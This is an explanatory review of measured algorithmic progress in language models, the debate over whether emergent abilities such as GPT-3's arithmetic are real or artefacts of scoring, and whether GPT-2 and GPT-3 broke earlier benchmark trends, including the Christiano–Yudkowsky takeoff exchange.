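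*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the least compute any model needed to reach a previously achieved level of ability fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. A few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, raise this estimate a good deal because they probably used far more compute than necessary, so a later model can match them with much less.

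In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has been the main driver of growth in capabilities in recent years. Kaplan led OpenAI's 2020 study of scaling laws and is now chief science officer of Anthropic. He reports that most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that outsiders have usually overestimated the amount. He still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

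Kaplan can see training records that outside researchers have to guess at, so his statement is good evidence about recent models. It is much weaker evidence about the period up to 2022, because developers now put a large effort into reinforcement learning after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks such as writing code and solving science problems. The estimates for earlier years cover pretraining only, and none implies a 15-month gain close to the 160-fold growth in compute from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

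### Why the figures differ

The yearly rates range from 1.57-fold to 60-fold, but they answer different questions.

| Estimate | Period | What it measures | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe and data experiment | 2019–2025 | Easy tests, at 10¹⁹ operations | 1.57-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Loss, extrapolated to the budgets of each year | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Published perplexities | About 3-fold |
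| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Recent models | Many tests combined | About 6-fold |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | 2023–2025 | Cheapest model at each level of ability | 16-fold to 60-fold |

A study that begins before 2017 includes the transformer, and one that ends after 2023 includes new kinds of training after pretraining. Some changes, such as choosing training text that resembles the test, also raise test scores while barely affecting the loss.

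The gain from better algorithms also depends on the scale of the models. For a budget of 10¹⁶ operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of perhaps 20-fold over the decade, less than the improvement in chips. Only developers with very large computing budgets gained by a factor of thousands.

Whether algorithms appear to make any progress can depend on which older method they are compared with. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last but otherwise the same, so nothing new is invented after the first model. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, because the LSTM falls further behind at every larger compute budget. Compared with an ordinary transformer, they are always twice as efficient.

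Compute and algorithms cannot have fully separate shares of the credit, because the transformer's advantage over earlier networks grew with compute. The transformer would have been a useful but modest improvement without larger compute budgets, and earlier networks would have gained less from the extra compute. An estimate can therefore assign the growing advantage to either algorithms or compute and still fit the same data.

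### Steady progress or rare steps

Ho and colleagues assume in their formula that methods improve at a constant rate, so its smooth trend is not evidence of steady progress. They also tested whether the rate changed at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was clearly faster after the start of 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, but the other dates made little difference. They conclude that there is no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, though they acknowledge that their data could miss a smaller one.

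Gundlach and colleagues think progress came in rare steps separated by long periods of small refinements. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which draws largely on their results, gives a similar account. It describes the transformer as the one very large change to the core design. It also describes the better balance of parameters and data as the correction of a mistake, since researchers otherwise kept their training settings close to the best available.

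Better data is a reason to doubt that rare steps explain all of the progress. Public text collections improved by an average of about 1.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, through wider collection and several generations of filtering. The improvement was uneven, as the poor result for the Pile shows, but no single invention accounts for it.

Progress that is steady in one period may not stay steady in the next. OpenAI has published the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same program code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The losses reflect the combined effect of compute, data and methods, so they do not show which of the three sped up.

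The largest change in method between 2015 and 2022 was the switch from LSTMs to transformers, but most of its benefit arrived gradually, as compute budgets grew. Gundlach and colleagues found that transformers had less than a tenfold advantage at the smallest budgets they tested. They estimate that the advantage was about 77-fold at 2017 budgets and several hundredfold at 2023 budgets. A researcher comparing the two in small models would have had good reason to switch, but could easily have missed how much the choice would matter later.

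## Why task scores can jump while loss falls smoothly

Small models showed some early signs of what larger ones would be able to do, but the usual tests often failed to detect them. On many tasks, scores stayed near chance through several model sizes and then rose steeply, while the same models' loss fell smoothly. Researchers call abilities that appear this way emergent. They still disagree about how often the jump in scores reflects a sudden change in the models and how often it results from the way people measured them.

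### GPT-3's arithmetic

The best-known example is GPT-3's arithmetic. OpenAI generated 2,000 random problems of each type and gave them to all eight sizes of the model, with 50 solved problems in the prompt. An answer counted only if it was exactly right. The table gives some of the scores from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. The last column gives scores, marked the same way, for a word puzzle in which the model has to turn "lyinevitab" back into "inevitably".

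| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition | Four-digit addition | Word puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0% | 0.15% | 0% | 4.6% |
| 350 million | 4.1% | 0.45% | 0.05% | 9.3% |
| 760 million | 3.5% | 0.30% | 0.05% | 10.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5% | 0.55% | 0% | 14.5% |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9% | 0.75% | 0.15% | 16.7% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 0.90% | 0.15% | 21.9% |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 8.4% | 0.40% | 27.7% |
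| 175 billion | 100% | 80.4% | 25.5% | 37.9% |

The six smallest models, which span a more than fiftyfold range of sizes, each got fewer than 1% of the three-digit additions right. The next model, about twice the size of the largest of these, got 8.4%, and the full GPT-3 got 80.4%.

Even the model with 6.7 billion parameters solved 18 of the 2,000 three-digit additions, where picking at random from all the possible sums would have solved about one. The 13-billion-parameter model already got more than half of the two-digit additions right. Anyone who saw that could have guessed that a much larger model would manage three digits, but not how large it would have to be.

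Memorisation does not explain GPT-3's arithmetic scores. OpenAI's team searched the training text for the three-digit problems and found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. Many of GPT-3's wrong answers came from failing to carry a one, which is a mistake in calculation rather than recall.

OpenAI trained no models between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. That last step in the table multiplies the size by 13.5, while each of the others multiplies it by 1.7 to 2.8. The scores could have jumped at one particular size within the gap or climbed steadily across it. But the gap cannot explain the previous step, where the score on three-digit addition rose ninefold as the model doubled in size.

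The shape of the curve also depends on the prompt. The 13-billion-parameter model got 73.0% of the two-digit additions right when the prompt contained one solved problem, compared with 55.5% when it contained 50, as in the table. Scores on the word puzzle rose gradually, so strict scoring does not always produce a jump.

### How researchers defined emergence

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) uses the arithmetic scores to argue that large models have a predictable loss but unpredictable abilities. The loss is an average over a huge body of text, and any one task is a tiny part of that text, so a model can go from failing at three-digit addition to succeeding while the loss barely changes. The paper compares this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a single day.

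Their other examples come from MMLU and programming. Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, while the 280-billion-parameter Gopher scored 60%. Here too the sizes were far apart, since DeepMind trained no Gopher model between 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters. The programming example is better evidence of a steep rise because the model sizes are close together. The share of a Google model's programs that solved the assigned problem rose from 6% at 68 billion parameters to 13% at 138 billion, after improving very little over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

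Jason Wei and colleagues gave the phenomenon its usual definition in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. On a chart, performance stays near chance up to some critical scale and then rises well above it. They collected dozens of examples, including these:

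- On TruthfulQA, a test of questions chosen because GPT-3 tended to answer them falsely, the smaller Gopher models did no better than chance. The largest scored more than 20% above it.
- Chain-of-thought prompting, where the prompt leads a model to write out intermediate steps, beat ordinary prompting on maths word problems only from about 10²³ operations of training compute, or roughly 100 billion parameters.
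- On Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 and Chinchilla stayed at chance at every size. PaLM rose clearly above it at 540 billion parameters.

The Word in Context result shows that a score that has stayed flat as models grew can still improve with further scaling. OpenAI had suggested that GPT-3's left-to-right design might explain its poor score, and proposed training a model of similar size that processes text in both directions. PaLM also processes text from left to right, but its score improved once the model was large enough.

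These thresholds can vary between models. Wei and colleagues found 14 tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, on which a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance while LaMDA and GPT-3, both more than twice as large, did not. Better training data is one possible reason. Google first found that training models to follow instructions hurt the performance of those with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only much larger ones, but another group soon made it work at 11 billion with a different network design.

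### The all-or-nothing calculation

Strict scoring can turn steady progress into a jump. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that the whole answer is right is *p* multiplied by itself ten times:

*P*(whole answer right) = *p*¹⁰

| Right per token | Loss per token, in nats | Wrong tokens in ten, on average | Whole answer right |
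|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

As a model's per-token accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, its average number of errors in a ten-token answer falls from five to two, but the share of answers it gets exactly right rises only to 11%. Increasing per-token accuracy to 95% removes another 1.5 errors on average and raises that share by 49 points, to 60%. On a chart of exact answers, the score therefore stays low for a long time and then climbs quickly, even though per-token accuracy improved steadily.

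A small test makes this worse. A model with a true score of 0.1% has a 90% chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test, and would then look the same as a model with no ability.

Multiple-choice tests have only one answer to get right, but they contain a different kind of cut-off. If a model's probability for the right option rises from 20% to 34% while a wrong option stays at 35%, its mark stays at zero. At 36% it gets full marks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which an underlying score *z* grows smoothly with scale *s*,

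*z* = *a* log *s* + *b*

and the test records only whether *z* is above some threshold. The recorded result then goes from 0 to 1 at a single point. This produces a steep curve for a whole test only if most of its questions have similar thresholds. If they vary widely in difficulty, the average score rises gradually even though each question is all-or-nothing.

### Re-scoring the same answers

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested this explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They gave two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems to the four sizes of GPT-3 that OpenAI then offered to the public. Under exact scoring, the longer answers showed the familiar jump. They then scored the same answers by edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to change, add or delete to correct them. By this measure, performance improved smoothly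 with model size.

They also generated many more test problems and went back to exact scoring. With the larger tests, even the smallest model did better than chance, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula predicts.

For other models, they had to rely on published BIG-Bench results. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had identified in BIG-Bench appeared under one of two metrics, exact match or multiple-choice grade. LaMDA's outputs were public, so the team re-scored them using the Brier score, the squared gap between a model's probabilities and the right answer. This score improves when a model raises its probability for the right option from 20% to 30%, and LaMDA's jumps disappeared under it.

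The team could also create jumps by changing how they measured performance. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted the photographs whose error was below a chosen cut-off, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 families of models, so researchers have many chances to find a jump by accident.

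This is strong evidence that some reported jumps are effects of scoring. It is weaker evidence that arithmetic ability itself improved smoothly, because only four models were available, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. A line through so few points can easily look smooth, especially with a 26-fold gap before the last one. The 13-billion-parameter model, at which OpenAI's own scores had started to rise steeply, was not available.

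If we treat each three-digit addition as having an answer of four independent digits, applying the formula to OpenAI's published scores implies a per-digit accuracy of 20% for the smallest model, 31% at 6.7 billion parameters, 54% at 13 billion and 95% at 175 billion. Accuracy rises by 11 points over a fiftyfold increase in size, then by 23 points with the next doubling. The calculation is rough, because carrying makes the digits depend on each other and GPT-3's tokens can cover several digits. But it suggests that strict scoring explains only part of the jump.

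Schaeffer and colleagues argued that some reported emergent abilities were mirages, but they did not claim that language models cannot have such abilities. They also had no access to Gopher, Chinchilla or PaLM.

### When only the whole answer is useful

People often need the whole answer to be right. A sum with one wrong digit can be off by thousands, and a program with one wrong token may not run. A smoother metric can give partial credit for an answer that is useless to the person who asked for it. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on what people want, and they knew of no study of whether human judgement has thresholds.

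Wei and colleagues had considered the scoring explanation a year earlier. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models' loss on the correct answers improved while their scores stayed near chance. Strict scoring could therefore hide progress. But they thought this did not explain why scores began to rise at a particular scale, or allow anyone to predict that scale.

The two sides are partly arguing about different properties. Schaeffer and colleagues define an emergent ability as a change that is both sharp and unpredictable. Users see a sharp change whenever only a complete answer is useful to them, whatever metric a researcher prefers. A developer who tracks the probability of each token may still be able to predict that change, but small errors in the per-token forecast become larger errors in the predicted task score. If the developer expects 90% accuracy per token and gets 95%,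 the predicted score on ten-token answers will be 35% and the actual score 60%.

Reviews have not settled on one view. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) leaves open whether an ability still counts as emergent if it jumps on a yes-or-no metric but rises smoothly on a finer one. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the Stanford work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still called the suddenness contested.

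### Thresholds in the loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues looked for jumps that survive a change of metric. They tested models at intermediate points in training on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar set of exam questions in Chinese, and measured accuracy, the probability given to the right option, and the Brier score. A model that splits its probability evenly among four options scores 25% on the first two and has a Brier score of 0.75.

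All three measures improved markedly only once the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. The Brier score has no cut-off, so it should have shown a slowly growing preference for the right options before that point. Their joint improvement is therefore better evidence for a real threshold than a jump in accuracy alone. It also means that changing the metric removes the jump on some tasks, as it did for LaMDA, but not on others.

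Du and colleagues therefore propose defining emergence by loss instead of size. They call an ability emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower loss have it (*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, 2025). This definition would help explain how a smaller model with better training data can show an ability that a larger one lacks. It makes little difference for Gopher and Chinchilla, because Wei and colleagues found that MMLU scores follow a similar curve whether plotted against compute or against perplexity on WikiText-103.

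However, a model's knowledge may not jump at the loss threshold. On MMLU, a model usually has to give the letter of the right option as well as know the answer. If it learned the facts gradually but learned to match answers to letters quickly, all three measures would improve together.

### Luck in training

Chance may explain other jumps. Training starts from random parameter values, so two networks with the same design and data can end up with different abilities. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small transformers many times on addition and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. The scores fell into two clusters instead of spreading around an average.

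To check whether strict scoring had created the clusters, the researchers measured the highest loss on any single token of the answer, and found that the clusters remained. This measure changes continuously, and an answer is likely to be exactly right only if all its tokens have a low loss.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 10% of training runs learn to add at one model size and 60% do at a size four times larger. The chance of success rises gradually, but a laboratory that trains one model of each size will most likely see a failure followed by a success, and may mistake this for a threshold. OpenAI published scores for only one model of each size, so luck could have affected the jump at 13 billion parameters. Small models are cheap to retrain, but few organisations can afford to train a model like GPT-3 enough times to check.

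A network can also change abruptly during training. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of small models' output, including word length and vocabulary, changed suddenly at the same time. Abrupt changes are therefore not unique to very large models, though a jump within one training run is different from a jump between two model sizes.

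### Tasks that need a minimum number of layers

Some thresholds follow from a network's design. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers, no matter how long it trains. Wei and colleagues had similarly suggested that a reasoning task with many sequential steps may need at least as many layers as steps.

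The retrieval task proves that size thresholds can be real, but it is artificial. Ordinary tasks often allow a way around such a limit. Google researchers fine-tuned models to write down the intermediate results of eight-digit addition, which helped models with as few as 40 million parameters. GPT-3, which had to answer at once, got only 9.3% of five-digit additions right. Writing out the steps lets a model reuse its layers for each one, so doing a task in one go can require a far larger model than doing it step by step.

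A researcher who sees a jump can check for each of these causes separately:

| Possible cause | How to check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scoring | Give partial credit, or measure the probability of the right answer on a larger test | GPT-3's four-digit addition |
| A gap in the sizes tested | Train models of sizes in between | GPT-3 between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters |
| Luck in training | Train the same model several times | Small transformers that learn addition |
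| A real threshold | Look for a jump that survives the other checks, and for a mechanism that explains it | Retrieval with too few layers |

Several causes can act together. In GPT-3's three-digit addition, strict scoring and a large gap between model sizes both made the rise look steeper. There may also have been a real change in how the 13-billion-parameter model added numbers, but the published scores are not enough to tell.

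### Abilities that prompts missed

All these explanations assume that the test elicited the model's ability. In *larger language models may disappoint you* (nost, 2021), a pseudonymous blogger argued that prompting often fails to do so. Language models are trained to continue text plausibly, including text by people who make mistakes, so a model that can do a task may still answer wrongly because it misjudged what kind of text it was continuing. Larger models get better both at inferring the intended task from a prompt and at doing it, so a rise in few-shot scores combines the two improvements.

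As evidence, nost pointed out that on most tasks GPT-3 did about as well with a prompt as a fine-tuned BERT that was 500 times smaller. Results on the Word in Context task fit this argument. Prompted models did not beat chance on it until PaLM reached 540 billion parameters, but the best fine-tuned system, with far fewer parameters, had scored 76.1% by 2020.

Fine-tuning can teach a skill as well as reveal one, so it may overstate what a small model could already do. nost replied that adjusting only a small subset of a model's parameters gives most of the benefit, which suggests that much of the skill was already there. The blogger went too far in predicting that larger models would be "smart" only in ways that GPT-2 already was, and later stopped fully endorsing the post. But the warning about prompts holds up. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* reviews work by Lu and colleagues, who attribute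 supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and the ability to use examples in a prompt.

Sometimes nobody thinks to look for an ability. Ganguli and colleagues describe how the makers of the fantasy game AI Dungeon fine-tuned GPT-3 for role-playing, and players found inputs that got it to discuss any topic.

### Forecasting task scores

Forecasting loss from small models worked well for GPT-3 and GPT-4, but task scores are harder to forecast because there is little trend to extrapolate while models still perform at chance.

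Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, developed a formula that allows for a flat start:

(*ε* − *ε*∞) / (*ε*₀ − *ε*)^α = *βx*^*c*

Here *ε* is the error after *x* training examples, *ε*₀ is the error from guessing and *ε*∞ is the lowest possible error. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. When α is zero, the formula is an ordinary power law that levels off at *ε*∞. When α is larger, the error can stay near *ε*₀, fall quickly and then settle into a power law.

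The team tested the formula on image recognition, translation, language modelling and some BIG-Bench tasks, and it usually predicted later results better than older formulas did. Each forecast reached only twice as far as the data it was based on. The team also found that the curve that best fits existing results may not predict later ones best. In one image test, an exponent of −0.24 fitted the early results best, but −0.40 predicted later ones better.

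OpenAI made a longer forecast for GPT-4. Its technical report describes how the team predicted scores on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They averaged the logarithm of the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed:

−average of log(pass rate) = *α* × *C*^(−*k*)

The logarithm removes much of the distortion from all-or-nothing marking. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts scores differently from one that solves it once in a hundred, though both would usually fail on a single attempt.

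The team registered its forecasts before training ended and published the result for one of six groups of problems, where the forecast was very accurate. They report that the other forecasts were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. The method works only on problems that small models sometimes solve, because it would otherwise have to take the logarithm of zero, and the team left out the 15 hardest. On a test of judging whether a past bet was wise, earlier models had got worse as they grew, but the team reports that GPT-4 reversed this trend.

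In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used about 100 public models instead of training their own. They reduced each model's scores on standard tests to a few measures of general ability, which rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute within each family of models. They then fitted an S-shaped curve relating these measures to the score on a harder task. Combining many families filled the gaps between model sizes that make the curve hard to see in a single family. For several supposedly emergent tasks, curves fitted to models trained with no more compute than Meta's Llama 2 7B (8.4 × 10²² operations) predicted the scores of larger models fairly well.

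The method needs some models whose scores have started to rise, because an S-shaped curve fitted only to models scoring at chance could turn upward almost anywhere. It also needs many models to compare, and there were few in 2020.

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues looked for signs of future improvement in models that still scored at chance on a task. Fine-tuned models began to improve at a smaller scale than prompted ones, and more fine-tuning data lowered that scale further. The team fitted a curve to this shift and extended it to zero fine-tuning to estimate the scale at which prompted models would begin to improve. They tested the method on MMLU, maths word problems, common-sense questions and judgements of grammar.

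In some cases, the researchers could tell from small models alone whether a model trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. This supports the view that small models contain hidden signs of later abilities, but a fourfold increase is small. Training GPT-3 took more than 13 times as much compute as training the next-largest model in its family.

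## Whether GPT-2 and GPT-3 broke the earlier trend

To judge whether progress was sudden over time, we need the record scores and their dates. Charts of scores against model size can show abilities that appear abruptly as models grow, but they reveal little about the pace of progress, because companies chose how quickly to build bigger models. On the standard tests, GPT-2 was less than two years ahead of the earlier trend, and on one test it was far behind the record. GPT-3 was about two to five years ahead, depending on the test and on which earlier results count as the trend.

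### Measuring a break in years

A common way to measure such breaks comes from AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. A discontinuity is an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above the level that past progress would lead us to expect. Its size is the number of years the old rate of progress would have needed to cover the same distance:

size in years = (actual score − score expected from the old trend) / old yearly rate

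For loss, the subtraction is reversed because lower is better. AI Impacts gives the example of chess programs, which in 2007 made a jump equal to slightly more than five years of progress at the earlier rate.

In 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, made a similar calculation for Go. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale of playing strength. DeepMind's AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, or 16 years of progress at the old rate. It arrived after five years, which put it 11 years ahead of the trend. Christiano's final estimate was about ten years, because AlphaZero also used more computing power and its rating was probably somewhat inflated.

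Whether GPT-3 broke the earlier trend depends a good deal on the start and end dates chosen for that trend.

### Record scores from 2013 to 2020

The table gives the best published single-model scores. The first three columns show perplexity, where lower is better, and the LAMBADA column shows the share of correct answers. An asterisk marks a model trained mainly on text from outside the benchmark.

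| Year | Penn Treebank | One Billion Word | WikiText-103 | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | – | 51.3 | – | – |
| 2014 | 78.4 | – | – | – |
| 2015 | 73.4 | – | – | – |
| 2016 | 62.4 | 30.0 | 40.8 | 49.0% |
| 2017 | 47.7 | 28.0 | 37.2 | – |
| 2018 | 46.5 | 23.0 | 18.7 | 59.2% |
| 2019 | 35.8* | 21.8 | 10.8* | 66.5%* |
| 2020 | 20.5* | – | 10.2* | 86.4%* |

The Penn Treebank series starts with an LSTM that Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals trained in 2014. Its 2019 entry is GPT-2, which OpenAI treated as the record when it published GPT-3. Nvidia's Megatron-LM set the other two starred records of 2019, and Microsoft's Turing-NLG set the WikiText-103 record of 2020.

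Progress followed a different pattern on each test. On One Billion Word, the loss fell by about 0.36 bits per word a year from 2013 to 2016, but by only 0.16 a year over the next three years. On WikiText-103, the steepest fall among models trained only on the benchmark's own text came in 2018, when a transformer by Baevski and Auli cut the record from 29.2 to 18.7, a little over a year ahead of the trend. LAMBADA's largest jump, from 7.3% to 49.0%, came within months of its release in 2016, when researchers started treating it as a reading test in which the program picks the missing word from the passage.

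### How far ahead GPT-2 and GPT-3 were

Penn Treebank has the longest series, so it allows the best test. From September 2014 to September 2018, the record perplexity fell from 78.4 to 46.5, or from 6.29 to 5.54 bits per word, which is 0.19 bits a year. GPT-3 appeared 20 months later, when the trend would have reached 5.23 bits. Its loss was 4.36 bits, which is 0.87 bits lower, or about 4.6 years of progress at the earlier rate.

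| Model | Test | Trend used | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Penn Treebank | 2014 to 2018 | 1.6 |
| GPT-2 | WikiText-103 | 2016 to January 2019 | Less than 0.1 |
| GPT-2 | LAMBADA | 2016 to 2018 | 0.5 |
| GPT-3 | Penn Treebank | 2014 to 2018 | 4.6 |
| GPT-3 | Penn Treebank | 2014 to GPT-2 | 1.9 |
| GPT-3, no examples in the prompt | LAMBADA | 2016 to 2018 | 1.8 |
| GPT-3, with examples | LAMBADA | 2016 to 2018 | 3.8 |

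One Billion Word is missing because OpenAI published no GPT-3 score for it, and GPT-2 fell far short of the record there.

On Penn Treebank, GPT-3 was 4.6 years ahead of the earlier trend if that trend excludes GPT-2, and 1.9 years ahead if it includes it. Someone extrapolating in early 2020 would naturally have included GPT-2, but someone asking whether the two models together changed the pace should leave it out. Measuring the 2014 to 2018 trend in perplexity instead of bits also reduces the lead from 4.6 years to 1.6, because perplexity makes early progress look larger.

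GPT-2 and GPT-3 are also hard to compare with earlier models. Until 2018 the record holders on Penn Treebank learned from under a million words of newspaper text. GPT-2 and GPT-3 learned from billions of words of web text and other sources, so part of their lead came from dropping a limit on training data that earlier researchers had accepted. The models that set the 2017 and 2018 records had a different advantage, because they kept adjusting their parameters as they read the test text.

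The Penn Treebank test best fits the slow-then-sudden pattern. Its record improved almost four times as fast between September 2018 and May 2020 as in the four years before. But it's hard to say that a period of faster progress had begun, because the loss on WikiText-103 fell by about 0.25 bits a year from Turing-NLG in early 2020 to Chinchilla in early 2022, less than half the rate of 2016 to 2019. Some slowing is normal as the loss approaches its minimum.

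### Christiano's case for continuity

In September 2021 Christiano debated these questions with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. GPT-3 was one of the cases they argued over in a broader debate about whether AI would transform the world gradually or abruptly. Christiano expected world output to double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. Yudkowsky thought the decisive change could come without the slower doubling as a warning.

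Christiano said that GPT-3 was much closer to his expectations than to Yudkowsky's. In his view, models become more useful fairly smoothly with each doubling in size. The first version of a new product is usually too weak to matter much, and people then improve it. He argued that large jumps do happen, but mostly in fields where few people have been working, as when a well-funded company replaced small teams and lone programmers in Go. As more money goes into a field, someone will already have taken the easy gains. GPT-3 was a lot of progress, but it also took a hundredfold increase in spending.

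He thought even the transformer had not produced much of a jump, and guessed that a carefully tuned LSTM would be only about three times behind on language modelling. Yudkowsky was sceptical of that figure. Gundlach and colleagues later estimated a much larger gap, which gives Yudkowsky some support, though they extrapolated from tiny models.

Yudkowsky mainly complained that it is easy to be unsurprised afterwards. He credited Dario Amodei, then a research leader at OpenAI, with having clearly expected models like GPT-2 and GPT-3, and said that Christiano needed a similar record of public forecasts. Christiano answered that he had moved his career into practical machine learning because he expected deep learning to work. He also offered to bet on almost any number Yudkowsky chose, including test scores, revenue and the size of future models.

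### Yudkowsky's case against smooth measures

Yudkowsky did not dispute that some measures were smooth, but he argued that people can nearly always find a smooth measure after the event, and that it may have little to do with what matters. In a nuclear reactor, for example, each neutron that splits an atom releases others. The reaction dies out if these cause slightly less than one further split on average and grows if they cause slightly more, so reactors at 0.999 and 1.001 behave completely differently despite being almost identical in design.

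*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate, gives another example, in which an AI's effective IQ triples every year. The year it rises from 5 to 15, the only result is a minor paper about better test scores, but the year it rises from 66 to 200, society is transformed. The rate is the same in both years, and a researcher who later found the right measure would see a steady trend.

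Yudkowsky asked Christiano how he would measure the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and whether that measure would capture the change in quality that many people had felt. Yudkowsky thought many abilities had appeared at once. But he also thought GPT-3 had very few uses because it was unreliable and incomplete, like a self-driving car that handles only 99% of road situations. So he was not claiming that GPT-3 had crossed the kind of threshold he worried about most.

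Christiano replied that usefulness is measurable too. Researchers can track how much people pay for a system or how well it does a job, and he expected those trends to be fairly smooth. He also argued that if Yudkowsky's view allowed any outcome before the decisive event, past events could not count in its favour. Yudkowsky said he expected some trends to break upwards but could not tell which. He compared this to buying insurance on a portfolio of trends instead of betting against a single one.

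Yudkowsky and Christiano did find one question on which they disagreed in advance, which was whether an AI system would be capable of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave this at least 16%. Christiano began at 4% and later moved to about 8%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores. This is modest evidence in favour of Yudkowsky, who had given the outcome about twice the probability, because it is a single result and both had thought it unlikely.

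### Gwern's objection to perplexity trends

In the comments on the published debate, one commenter charted the record perplexity scores on the Penn Treebank and concluded that GPT-3 was a discontinuity of only one or two years. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on machine learning, thought perplexity was the wrong measure because nobody used GPT-3 for its perplexity.

A forecaster who had drawn the trend perfectly still could not have known from it at what loss a model could write useful programs or learn a task from a few examples, or whether that would take 100 million parameters or 100 billion. They also could not have known the economic value of reducing the loss by another hundredth of a bit. Gwern wrote that OpenAI's researchers may have believed in scaling, but in 2015 they could not have said that interesting behaviour would start at around a billion parameters.

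Gwern's explanation for why the loss looks so smooth is that a model acquires many separate skills, each of which improves slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The loss averages over hundreds or thousands of these S-shaped curves, so the individual jumps disappear. Technical methods also improve along S-shaped curves. A long trend continues only if someone keeps finding a new method when the last one stops improving, so plotting the trend does not explain why it continued.

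Gwern therefore thought the important thing about GPT-3 was that the trend had held when many people expected it to stop. The GPT-3 paper made little impression at first. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, an essay written two years later, Gwern recalls that the usual reaction was disappointment that a model over 100 times the size of GPT-2 had made only moderate gains.

Another commenter replied that researchers do study how loss relates to performance. Google's work on its chatbot Meena, for example, had found a nearly linear relationship between perplexity and how sensible and specific people judged its answers to be. The same commenter found it suspicious that the supposedly discontinuous qualities were so often hard to measure. Christiano added that people usually extrapolate scores on tasks they care about, not just perplexity, and that GPT-3 had disproved predictions of an early end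 to the trend.

Another reply compared perplexity to the number of transistors on a chip. Nobody in the 1970s could have predicted the smartphone from a graph of transistor counts, but the graph was a good reason to expect surprising new products. This comparison seems right, but accepting it also means granting much of Gwern's point. People can use a trend in loss to foresee that large changes are coming, but not which ones.

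### What the disagreement turned on

Much of the dispute was about which measure counts. GPT-3 broke moderately from the earlier trend in loss over time. On three-digit addition, it far outscored smaller versions of the same model, although strict marking exaggerates such jumps. On revenue, one commenter supposed that GPT-3 was the first language model that a company could sell as a general product, in which case revenue rose from zero soon after it appeared. The reply was that every product goes from no sales to some sales, and that the curve might be smooth from then on. Both points are true, but a forecaster who wanted to know when sales would begin needed to know how good a model had to be, and the Penn Treebank trend did not show that.

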